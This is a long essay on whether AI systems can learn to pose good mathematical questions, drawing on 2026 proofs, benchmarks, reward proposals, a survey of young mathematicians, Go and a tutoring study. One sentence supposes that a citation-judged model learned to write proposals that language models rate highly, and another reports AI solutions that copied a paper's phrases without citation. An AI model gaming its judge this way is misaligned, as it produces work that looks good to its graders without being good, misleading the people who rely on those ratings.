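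The proof of Khot's unique games conjecture comes closer to opening a new question. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximate answer than a standard method gives is as hard as solving the most difficult problems in a large class. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent many years working towards a proof, read OpenAI's manuscript on the night of its release. She found that the AI had used a strange recursive construction to invent "a completely new bizarre code", a way of storing information with built-in redundancy. Her husband published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She still suspected that a proof might exist with a more natural code. This is a new question about the AI's invention, but Moshkovitz raised it herself, hoping to find a proof that didn't need the AI's code.

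The "price" in the matrix proof is a definition, and a definition can open a subject, as that of Lorentzian polynomials did. OpenAI's model also had to settle how few resources a network needs to test whether words are distinct, a question that can be understood without matrices. That question served as an intermediate step, as many do in long proofs by people. Whether it becomes more than that depends on whether other researchers use the price for something else or start studying such networks for their own sake.

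Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to formulating the thirteen statements. Holtz has already built on the guide in a paper. But the statements divide up an argument that a computer has already checked, and a readable proof of all thirteen would explain the theorem without necessarily leading to new number theory.

Two months is too short to judge any of these. When Khot published his conjecture in 2002, it was a technical statement about a particular type of puzzle. In 2004, he and three colleagues showed that the conjecture, if true, would settle how well anyone can approximate one famous problem, and in 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed the same for a whole family of problems. If one of OpenAI's October manuscripts contains a question as good as Khot's, mathematicians would start to notice in 2028 at that pace.

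## Is there a reason AI could not learn to ask good questions?

Someone who doubts that AI can ask good mathematical questions may mean that it does not do so now, that it cannot learn to with present training methods, or that no machine ever could. Huh's reported words are consistent with all three. Present training teaches a model to predict text and then rewards it, mainly for answers that can be checked. New training methods could remove a limit of the present ones, but not a limit that applies to all machines.

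### What AI does not do yet

The claim about present systems has the most support. Neither the conjecture-making programs nor the results of 2026 are a clear counterexample, though nobody asked the models behind those results to choose their own problems.

Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, said in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?* that mathematicians will never be obsolete because AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, which he thinks few people can ask either, rather than the follow-up questions that chatbots offer. He explained that researchers stuck on a hard problem ask smaller questions that might shed light on it, perhaps 30 over 20 or 30 years. Maybe nine out of ten are dumb, but each of those rules out a path. The skill is recognizing which guesses are false and which might still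 lead somewhere, and Ono said AI wasn't always great at that.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, posted this interview in July 2026, but it was probably a year old. Ono gave it at the meeting where mathematicians wrote the hardest problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark. Another participant, Yang-Hui He, told Scientific American that he worked on the hardest problems in summer 2025. Ono hoped that AI would score zero on the new problems for quite some time, but by April 2026 it had solved many of the benchmark's hardest problems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, an essay by Maissam Barkeshli, Michael Douglas and Michael Freedman. Ono also dreamed that AI might help to prove something close enough to the Riemann hypothesis to secure its consequences, and OpenAI's model did roughly that in October. AI has therefore exceeded his expectations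 for answering questions, but it has not yet made his remark about asking them out of date.

Shing-Tung Yau, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made a similar judgement in June 2026. He said in CGTN's *Shing-Tung Yau* (2026) that AI can solve many "nice, cute questions" but is far from the breakthroughs that reshape mathematics as a whole. He may still be right if he meant ideas that change what mathematicians work on, but if he meant solving the most famous problems, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made his judgement out of date about five months later.

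### Nobody can mark a question right or wrong

A model that learns to prove theorems gets clear feedback. It attempts a proof, a checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. No program can grade a question this way. Kambhamettu and colleagues, who built an agent that extends published theorems, think researchers have studied the choice of problems less than proofs because there is no clear criterion for what makes a conjecture worth pursuing.

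Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman expect AI to discover new mathematics very soon, but even they say that how to reward a program for exploring or for inventing abstractions is an open research problem. Rewarding a program for reaching anything new works in a maze but fails in mathematics, where almost every new statement is worthless. Suppose a program starts with ten theorems and keeps joining pairs of its latest results with the word "and". It has about 100 new theorems after one round, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, all true but not worth reading.

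This is a good argument that present training methods cannot teach AI to ask good questions, unless someone finds a reward that tracks a question's worth. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried citations as such a reward in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other, and trained language models to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts. Their best model was right for 89.7% of mathematics pairs, up from 79.9% before this training. On mathematics papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, it was right for 86.5%, up from 77.9%.

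They then used a smaller judge of this kind to train another model to propose follow-up ideas to a given paper. The model earned a reward each time the judge chose its idea over another. Three other language models compared its ideas with those it produced before training, and a majority chose the new ones in 81.5% of cases. But nobody carried out the ideas, so the model may have learned to write proposals that language models rate highly.

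An abstract also reveals much more than a question does. It usually states the answer, and it identifies the topic, which may be fashionable. Tong and colleagues still found improvements when they matched papers by topic or by author. Gangloff made a stricter comparison, between results in the same mathematics paper, and tried to predict which ones later papers would cite. A language model was right for 59% of pairs. Predictions based only on the type of result and whether the introduction stated it were slightly better, at 62.5%.

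Some important work is also slow to attract citations, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on citations would have had little basis for favouring Read's question about chromatic polynomials, which took forty years to produce results.

It might be better to reward a definition for being useful. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman discuss one formula that measures how much a definition shortens existing mathematics. Suppose a text is 100 symbols long and contains the same eight-symbol phrase five times. A definition that takes ten symbols to write and replaces each phrase with a single symbol cuts the text to 65 symbols. The text and the definition together take up 75 symbols, so the definition scores 25. But the formula gives credit for shortening what mathematicians have already written, and much of the value of Lorentzian polynomials came from theorems that did not exist when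 the polynomials were defined.

The three also propose giving a program random equations to solve in whole numbers, and crediting it for theorems and concepts that help it solve more of them. Kummer's ideal numbers could have earned credit this way, because he introduced them while working on such an equation. Credit could be much harder to earn in a field without a large supply of similar problems. These proposals show that a reward for good questions is conceivable, but nobody has yet used one to train a model whose questions mathematicians adopted.

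### Who decides what is worth understanding?

Even a model that predicted citations perfectly would be following mathematicians' preferences. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts a "checklist model" of progress, in which mathematics advances when someone proves an item on a human-made list of major problems, with a "generative encounter model", in which mathematics has no fixed list and its direction depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. John von Neumann held a related view in 1947. He wrote that mathematical ideas begin in experience, but that almost entirely aesthetic motives govern the subject afterwards (quoted by Peter Woit in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*).

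Many speakers at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 took this side. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reports a rough consensus that people still have to find the right concepts, understand why proofs work and decide which questions matter. Terence Tao suggested judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that people might be able to outsource thinking within a few years but could never outsource understanding. Not every speaker thought that concepts would remain a human speciality, since Freedman also spoke, weeks after publishing his essay with Barkeshli and Douglas.

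If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, then people ultimately decide whether a question helped. But this doesn't prevent a machine from proposing it. Mathematicians sometimes pose a problem in a field they don't work in, and it becomes important because the people in that field take it up. The argument therefore supports a claim about who judges questions, which is weaker than any of the three claims about who can ask them.

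Gangloff found that much of a community's taste is shared, at least for theorems, which is evidence against the idea that taste is too varied or too private for an outsider to learn. He fitted one set of weights to three ways in which Mathlib users single out important results. The shared weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal that separate weights provided. Giving algebra, probability and other fields their own weights didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

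Part of this taste also carried over to other communities. The weights from Mathlib predicted which theorems in another formal library, Metamath, belong to a well-known list of 100 theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself. These communities all learned from the same mathematical tradition, however, and *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) suggests that what counts as interesting probably differs between centuries and societies. A model that has learned current taste may therefore be poor at predicting how that taste will change.

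Language models may also be too uniform. When Mishra and colleagues had people and models rate competition problems, most models didn't match the spread of people's ratings for the same problem. A pool of four models matched it much better than any single model. Uniformity could matter in research, because a field benefits when some people pursue a question that most of their colleagues consider dull. In a separate test, three models wrote 90 competition problems, and people found the valid ones engaging. But the researchers had removed the invalid problems by hand, and a good competition problem doesn't have to lead to anything else.

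People also learn taste from examples, by reading good papers and watching what their teachers choose to work on. Ono came close to saying machines might do the same. He wondered whether his own sudden insights came simply from building up enough connections and doing what neural networks do, "but just biologically". If he is right about himself, his view that AI can't ask good questions describes a limit of the systems he had seen, not a permanent difference between AI and people.

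### Ideas that earlier texts do not contain

In 2025, Martin Hairer, a 2014 medalist who later signed the medalists' statement, gave a different reason for doubt. He said in Nazarbayev University's *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025* that AI looks for the most plausible answer in its data and "does not create new ideas". He added that in applying mathematics to everyday life, the hard part is often finding out how to ask a mathematical question at all.

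*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) develops a similar argument in more detail. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, from deduction, which derives consequences from assumptions, and abduction, which comes up with a new explanation. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction but has no mechanism for abduction. His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein had few observations that called for a new theory, so he could not have found it just by compressing data into patterns. Zahavy's argument is about language models, so he is claiming a limit of present methods rather than of all machines. He sees more hope in world models, which learn to simulate their surroundings, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*.

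*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tests whether a model can reach a concept missing from its training. The researchers trained small language models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of an answer like 10, never as a number in its own right. The models failed on sums such as 3 − 3 = 0, though leaving out any other digit in the same way caused no such trouble. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero. Models that had first learned English from text without arithmetic needed about half as many examples.

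This is evidence that a new concept can be harder for a model than a new combination of familiar ones. But the larger models had only 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, and were trained on almost no mathematics. People were also slow to invent zero. About 2,400 years passed between the Babylonian symbol for an empty place in a number and 628, when Brahmagupta defined zero as a number.

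Gangloff's *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) answers Zahavy by arguing that new mathematical ideas do not all come from one kind of jump. Mathematicians may turn an existing practice into a formal rule, import an analogy, respond to the constraints of a problem or uncover a structure hidden in a distant field. A machine might be able to do some of these but not others. Huh and his colleagues imported an analogy when they looked for Hodge theory where there was no shape, and programs such as Moonshine already move ideas between fields, though with much less success. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) cites another critic of Zahavy, Farmer, who disputes that a system needs a body to make such jumps.

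Results from 2026 also count against the reason Hairer gave. He helped write *First Proof* (2026), which tested AI on ten unpublished questions from mathematicians' own research. In February, the best public systems struggled with many of them. In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four systems on ten new problems in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), and 30 expert referees helped grade the solutions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten, including one about stochastic partial differential equations, Hairer's own field. The winning solution to that problem took a new approach that impressed the referees, which suggests that looking for plausible answers does not rule out new ideas.

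Still, the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved one problem by translating a proof from an earlier paper, and several solutions copied phrases from that paper without citing it. Earlier predictions about AI's limits in mathematics failed mainly on problems whose answers people or programs could check, which are the kind that training rewards. The failure of those predictions is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but it is only weak evidence that AI will learn to ask good questions.

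AI may also have less need for new concepts than people do. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues that the limits of human thinking shaped mathematics, and that language models can use more computation instead. It leaves open whether the models can form new abstractions or only combine old ones. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman reply that even a machine a billion times faster than people would need abstractions. They report that the longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines, but would take about 10¹⁰⁴ lines with every definition written out in full. No computer could write that out, so a machine would also have to find good definitions to go further.

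### Could any machine do it?

Hardly any of these arguments apply to all possible machines. One that might is an old one by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which Zeng, Griffiths and Lake discuss. Fodor reasoned that to learn a concept, a mind has to form a hypothesis about it, which it can't do unless it can already express the concept. If he is right, nobody can get from a weaker set of concepts to a more powerful one by learning. But the argument applies equally to children and mathematicians, so anyone who uses it against AI needs a separate reason why people can invent concepts and machines can't.

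The 2024 work on geometry includes an undecidability result about programs that prove interesting theorems. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The result is an obstacle to any general method for recognizing such programs, but it doesn't stop a particular program from finding something interesting. The work proposes asking experts what they find interesting because of this obstacle.

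### Why some expect AI to pose its own problems

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman imagine a society of AI agents that pose problems for each other, prove theorems and keep a list of useful concepts. They think this could work partly because programs that started with very little mathematics have found significant concepts, though people already knew them. Language models also learned the layered structure of grammar without anyone explaining it, and the three expect them to learn the layers of mathematical abstraction too.

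They also suggest that a program could look for ambitious questions by searching for statements that, if true, would turn many known results into special cases or connect fields that seem unrelated. Huh's belief that one kind of structure lies behind every natural log-concave sequence is one such statement. Its appeal comes from how much it would explain, and a program could try to measure that.

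But their own checklist for a machine that discovers mathematics is demanding. The machine should produce a research programme and not just proofs, select a few of its results as discoveries, and give reasons for the choice. Three language models graded five existing systems on this list, and none gave any system full marks for producing a research programme. The authors also don't expect people to run out of questions, because mathematics has more directions than any number of machines could explore.

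Other researchers share at least some of this expectation. At a Heidelberg Laureate Forum panel, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora seemed to think that AI would generate questions as well as answer and check them, Physics World reports. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University pointed out there that AI already gets results in a day or two that used to take months. Faster answers would let a machine test and discard more questions, which helps if it can recognize the good ones. The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme that aims to build an AI co-author able to propose useful abstractions and prove results about them, according to the Stanford Daily.

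### How to find out

Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that finding new conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, but they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can do it. A fair test would have to hide who asked each question and then wait to see what each question led to.

In one possible test, mathematicians and AI systems would read the same recent papers and pose one question about each paper. The AI systems would have to choose which questions to submit, because if a person picked the best of a thousand, the choice would reflect that person's taste. An editor would rewrite all the questions in the same style, and experts would rate them without knowing their source. The organizers could include some statements from a simple program to check that the experts can tell good questions from bad ones. They would then publish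 every question, still without its source, and count after five and ten years how many of them other researchers had pursued.

Kambhamettu and colleagues' blind comparison of 12 pairs of conjectures was a small part of such a test, but AI agents wrote both conjectures in every pair, and the study did not track what later happened to the conjectures. Even if experts really preferred one source two times out of three, a test would need about 70 pairs to have a good chance of detecting that preference.

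Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto came closer in research on language technology. In a 2024 study that Tong and colleagues cite, experts rated research ideas from people and from a language model without knowing the source, and judged the model's ideas more novel. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model lost its lead. The model is now old, and an idea for an experiment is different from a mathematical question, but the result is a good reason not to rely on initial ratings alone.

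AI's speed at answering questions creates a new difficulty for the second half of the test. If a model settles a published question within hours, nobody will pursue it for years, however good it was, so counting the papers that try to answer it would be misleading. It would be better to count the later questions, definitions and methods that grew out of it, which is also how Huh's own questions proved valuable.

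## Does rewarding only answers turn mathematics into a game?

Counting the questions that grow out of an earlier one takes years. A hiring committee or an AI company that wants a measure of success this month can count solved problems instead. Huh's warning probably starts from this difference, although his reported remarks leave out the steps between it and his conclusion. The full argument would be that answers become the goal because they are easy to count. Work that improves understanding without producing an answer would then be rewarded less, so people would do less of it and lose the curiosity and insight that came with it. AI increases the supply of answers, but most of these steps could happen without it.

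### Caring about the score

The topologist William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the goal of mathematics is understanding. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, one of his examples, relied on a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over it had little to do with whether the theorem was true, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. He also complained that the usual picture of mathematics, in which people write definitions and prove theorems about them, doesn't explain where the questions come from. Mathematicians compete for what he called theorem-credits, and he thought their emphasis on these credits held the subject back.

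In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes players who adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. A marathon runner could reach the finish line sooner by taxi, but that would defeat the purpose, and after the race the finish line no longer matters. *Value Capture* (2024) describes a less healthy relationship with a goal, in which people with rich and subtle values enter an institution that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and come to base their decisions on the number. Someone who bought a step counter to get healthier may walk on an injured ankle to reach the day's target.

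Huh does not mention Thurston or Nguyen in his reported remarks, but Nguyen's distinction makes his warning clearer. A mathematician who works for the struggle would refuse a finished proof from an AI system, as the runner refuses the taxi, while one who cares only about the number of publications would submit it. Huh's warning can be read as a fear that mathematics will fill up with the second kind of mathematician.

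### Questions a computer can mark

Answers are easiest to count when a computer can mark them. One example is the square whose colourings led to Read's conjecture. If the question is how many ways there are to colour it with ten colours, a program can mark the answer by comparing it with 6,570, but it can't mark an explanation of why the coefficients of the colouring polynomial rise and then fall.

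Epoch AI built its FrontierMath benchmark around questions that a program can mark, but much harder than usual. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, the Berkeley graduate student seewoo5 (2026) recalls a 2025 meeting where about 35 mathematicians each brought one or two research-level problems with concrete answers. They found that the strongest versions of ChatGPT could solve many of these in 15 minutes, so they had to think of harder ones.

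The test had a cost for mathematics. Yang-Hui He, who also took part, explains in Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?* that the solutions were new results, but that the participants had signed confidentiality agreements and gave up publishing them. Other mathematicians therefore could not learn from the results. He considered this worthwhile because he believes that AI can benefit research. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI apologized in January 2025 for not disclosing this at first, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*

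First Proof, the test Hairer helped write, is closer to real research and asks for proofs, which experts have to read. But the organizers still had to choose questions that suited a test. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford explains in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* that they avoided any question that needed a picture or an answer longer than five pages.

Another organizer, Lauren Williams of Harvard, divides research into finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those. First Proof tests only the answering, because that is the easiest part to measure. Abouzaid adds that mathematicians tend to judge a solution by the questions it raises, and that some are disappointed when the answer to a conjecture leaves nothing more to ask. First Proof would give such a solution full marks. According to Scientific American's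 *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the organizers required AI companies to provide access and transparency for the second round, so benchmark organizers can require more than a correct answer.

### From measure to goal

A benchmark does no harm to mathematics if people treat it only as a measurement. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks AI companies have gone further. She said in The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026) that companies use hard problems as a training ground, whereas mathematicians also value the methods and ideas they discover on the way to a solution. Her example was OpenAI's October release. The next day, the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and changed 14, and Kra said she would have told a student to take more time. Three withdrawals is a low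 rate of serious error, but her main complaint was that a reader who gets stuck has nobody to ask.

Universities were counting results long before AI companies did. Park Han-woo, a social scientist at Yeungnam University, told 정 that the medalists' statement continues a series of warnings. By his summary, a 2015 manifesto from Leiden warned that numbers should not replace scholarship, and the medalists now warn that speed and mass-produced answers should not replace understanding. He didn't want this to become an argument for keeping AI out of research. Despite his fear of a mathematical wasteland, Sang-il Oum also said he would welcome language models that helped people understand mathematical structures and methods. Hyunwoo Kwon was more pessimistic, and worried that research with language models leaves no time for beginners' ideas to reach established mathematicians.

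Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, a 2026 Fields Medalist, has described how the prize changed his choice of questions. For most of his career he liked to work on "cool little things here and there", and he told himself not to think about the medal. Two years before the decision, he realized he had a chance. He dropped the fun side projects for work he expected the judges to value, and "sacrificed enjoyment to try and win it", he says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*.

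This looks like value capture, and AI had nothing to do with it. But Tsimerman thought the judges wanted depth and impact, not a large number of answers. One of the papers he finished was a project he had long wanted to complete but had put off because its details were tedious. A reward can change what people work on without making the work shallow, if the judges consider more than the number of answers. Few early-career mathematicians can rely on that, because a committee with hundreds of applications has less time to read than a prize committee.

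### Work without a countable answer

In a July 2026 talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Terence Tao explained why counting answers used to work reasonably well. He assumed that AI would soon be able to do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and that mathematicians would then have to ask why they do mathematics and what counts as success. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* summarizes his answer for problem-solving. Someone finds a proof and checks it, people explain it to each other, the community accepts and uses it, and it eventually reaches a textbook. Engineers and physicists learn from the textbooks, and so did the AI systems.

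AI is good at finding and checking proofs. Tao said mathematicians used to judge work by such outcomes alone, which worked until people found a way to "automate outcomes without process". Before that, someone who had solved a hard problem almost always understood it, so a committee could find people who understood mathematics by looking for those who had proved theorems. If a machine proved the theorem, the committee learns much less about the person's understanding.

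If anyone can buy answers, committees have a good reason to stop rewarding them, which could keep mathematics from turning into Huh's game. Etingof and Gerovitch, for example, want hiring to depend more on talks and discussion and less on papers alone. But committees may take years to change, and until then they will be rewarding answers that no longer show what they used to.

Some early-career mathematicians already notice the effects. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. The three researchers, all at MIT, collected the answers between 17 September and 8 October and published about half of the written comments, chosen at random.

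One respondent finds it harder to justify small steps towards a theory once AI has "bashed out" the problem that was supposed to test it. This kind of loss is what we would expect from the chain. Gowers defended such problems because each one contains a difficulty that people can't yet state precisely. If AI solves the problem in some other way, people may understand the difficulty no better than before, but they can no longer use the problem to show that the theory is making progress. Another respondent says it has become impossible to publish partial results, even on an original problem, because somebody might quickly use AI to finish it.

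People may also stop sharing questions. One respondent writes that you can no longer put open problems or future directions in a paper, because somebody else might solve them first. If Read had kept his list of unsolved problems to himself, Huh might never have started on the colouring conjecture. Another respondent, who doesn't use AI, no longer knows what to work on except problems of their own that nobody has written down. So some people may now come up with more questions of their own but tell fewer colleagues about them.

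These comments show how the damage could happen, but not how common it is. By contrast, one person was relieved that new results would count for less, and expected this to improve teaching and end the pressure to publish. Another feared that if the criteria stay the same, jobs will go to those who can afford the best models.

### When one person answered too much

Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. In the early 1970s he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved one major theorem after another, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. They advised students against it because they had heard Thurston was solving all its open problems. He was sure plenty of interesting questions remained. He thought people left because his papers were hard to learn from and because they saw little credit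 left for themselves.

When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he instead spent his time explaining his way of thinking and was slow to publish theorems he knew how to prove, which left some for others. That subject flourished, though it also had a big problem to work on, his own geometrization conjecture about the possible shapes of such spaces, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003.

The comparison is only one mathematician's account of his own career, and the two subjects differed in other ways. Still, it is the closest precedent for October 2026, when hundreds of answers arrived at once with little explanation. Kra said of that release that the community can't digest so many papers and that people lose the motivation to do research, which is almost what Thurston said about foliations. Thurston's experience also suggests that the harm depends on how answers arrive, because his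 work drove people out of one field and drew them into another.

### Are young mathematicians leaving?

Of the 266 people who answered the survey's question about staying in academic mathematics after a PhD or postdoc, 69.9% said the probability had fallen over the last couple of months.

The number doesn't measure how far the probability fell, so somebody who went from 60% to 55% counts the same as somebody who decided to leave. The question didn't mention AI, though the one before it did. The survey had a separate question about whether AI will make it harder to get a permanent job, and people who think their prospects are good may still want to leave. Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous science. They distributed it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone answered before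 OpenAI's release of 6 October, and opinions may have changed since.

The survey also provides little evidence about Huh's particular fear. Its questions covered motivation and personal growth, but not whether people ask fewer or worse questions than before. In written comments, respondents gave many reasons for leaving, including less funding, competition from AI and the wish to work on AI safety instead. Someone who leaves because of a university budget cut has not necessarily lost any curiosity. One respondent predicted that mathematics would "become a game for AI agents", but this differs from Huh's worry because people would no longer take part.

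The mood had been better in July, when Understanding AI's reporter spoke to over 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. The Navier–Stokes announcement came between those conversations and the survey. The groups also differed, because the reporter spoke to prominent professors as well as students. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, called AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career". He had already built his reputation, and several survey respondents complained that tenured professors overlook this advantage.

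### What happened to Go players

Professional players of the board game Go faced superhuman machines ten years earlier. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied the effect on other players in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. Using a strong Go program, they rated each move by how close the player's chance of winning after it was to the chance after the program's preferred move.

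Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded in the same position before, and these new moves were more often good. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025) examined about 750,000 moves and found that play improved most early in the game and agreed more closely with the program's suggestions. Players may therefore have copied some of their new moves from machines. Both studies compare play before and after the programs arrived, so other changes in professional Go could explain part of the improvement.

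The studies show that people can become more inventive inside a game, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that people stop thinking when machines do it better. But the rules and aim of Go are fixed, so players never have to ask what the game should be, and a new move is a new answer. The studies therefore don't help much if Huh's fear is that mathematics will turn into a game.

Go tournaments also forbid players to consult a program during a game. A professional can study with AI all week but has to win using only what they remember, so the profession still rewards understanding. Mathematics has no such rule, and a person can publish a machine's proof without having learned anything from it.

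Lee retired in November 2019 and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Tournaments still paid prize money for beating human opponents when he left, so keeping the rewards may not be enough to keep people interested.

### What happened in a school

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of that chatbot that teachers had helped design. This version gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

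| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice score was a proxy for learning, but with the chatbot it went up while learning went down. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot helped. Many students just asked for the answer, and those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. This is good evidence for one step of the argument, that people can collect answers and end up understanding less without noticing.

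The exams came right after practice and covered ordinary school mathematics, so the experiment can't show what happens to a doctoral student over five years. It also didn't measure curiosity. The tutor's students did no worse on the exam, which counts against blaming AI in itself. But they did no better, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

Peter Sarnak of Princeton, who was Tsimerman's doctoral adviser, doubts that beginners should use AI at all. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), he says that students who turn to it after being stuck for 20 seconds never develop real intuition. He recommends blackboard lectures and handwritten exams until the end of undergraduate study. One survey respondent says that each time they ask AI to explain an argument instead of working through it, the work gets harder to do the next time.

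### Mathematics was a contest long before AI

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other 30 problems. Fior's were all cubic equations, which he believed nobody else could solve, but Tartaglia found a method just in time and won. Gerolamo Cardano published the method ten years later. For the equation x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

No ordinary number has a negative square, yet the equation has the ordinary solution x = 4. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli published rules for calculating with square roots of negative numbers, and showed that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add to 4. His work was an early step towards the complex numbers that Huh later put on the corners of graphs in place of colours.

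So a contest over answers led to a very productive question about what these impossible numbers were. It also encouraged secrecy. Fior learned his method from Scipione del Ferro, who never published it, much as some survey respondents now keep their open problems to themselves. Competition alone doesn't turn mathematics into the kind of game Huh warns about, because for most of its history people could win only by understanding something new. His warning is stronger if the worry is that people can now win without understanding anything new.

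Tsimerman sees nothing wrong with wanting to win. He told Quanta Magazine that he finds truth and beauty in mathematics when he looks at it from a distance, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." He loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it. His competitiveness hasn't kept him from building theory. In 2018, he and two colleagues proved a conjecture from the 1970s, and in doing so developed a framework for showing that certain spaces have a hidden algebraic structure. Sarnak calls him both a problem solver and a theory builder.

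But Tsimerman's training did not reward only answers. Sarnak gave him problems that were probably too hard, and when Tsimerman came back months later with nothing, Sarnak said "Great" and gave him another. He wanted his student to learn what makes hard problems hard. A department that counted only answers would have recorded some of Tsimerman's most useful months as failures. One of Sarnak's problems was the André–Oort conjecture, about special points in certain geometric spaces. Tsimerman proved an important case in his dissertation and finished the full proof with two colleagues in 2021.

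AI could also damage mathematics by discouraging people who, like Tsimerman, love winning. He expects AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and warns that many people who mainly enjoy solving problems may not want to continue. He has stopped taking graduate students. If they left, fewer people might ask good questions, even if every university valued understanding above all else.

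### The knights in Huh's video game

A game can also make someone curious. Huh told Okounkov and Konyaev (2022), in *专访菲尔兹奖得主许埈珥*, that he wasn't especially interested in mathematics at school. But he remembered a puzzle from the horror video game *The 11th Hour*, in which the player has to swap black and white chess knights.

A simpler puzzle of this type, about 500 years old, uses a three-by-three board with white knights in the top corners and black knights in the bottom corners. Moving them at random is unlikely to solve it. But if you draw a point for each square and a line for each possible knight's move, the eight outer squares form a single ring, and no knight can reach the middle. The knights can't pass each other on the ring, so to swap sides they must all move halfway round it, which takes four moves each, or 16 in total. The drawing is a graph, and Huh later became famous for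 his work on graph colourings.

The puzzle had fixed rules and a single goal, all set by somebody else, but it could still teach a player to look for hidden structure. Huh's own memory is therefore a counterexample to the idea that anything like a game is bad for curiosity, and his warning is more plausible if it is about a whole profession that only keeps score. Nguyen's distinction matters here because a boy who plays for fun can stop whenever he likes, while a postdoc who needs a job cannot ignore what committees count.

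### Would faster answers leave more time for questions?

If machines do the technical work, people may have more time to think about what to ask. One survey respondent says they now spend less time on details and more on the big picture and on formulating problems, but expects AI to take over those tasks too within about a year. Yang-Hui He isn't worried about AI proving the theorems. He just wants to know the answers, and thinks people will still decide what is interesting and why.

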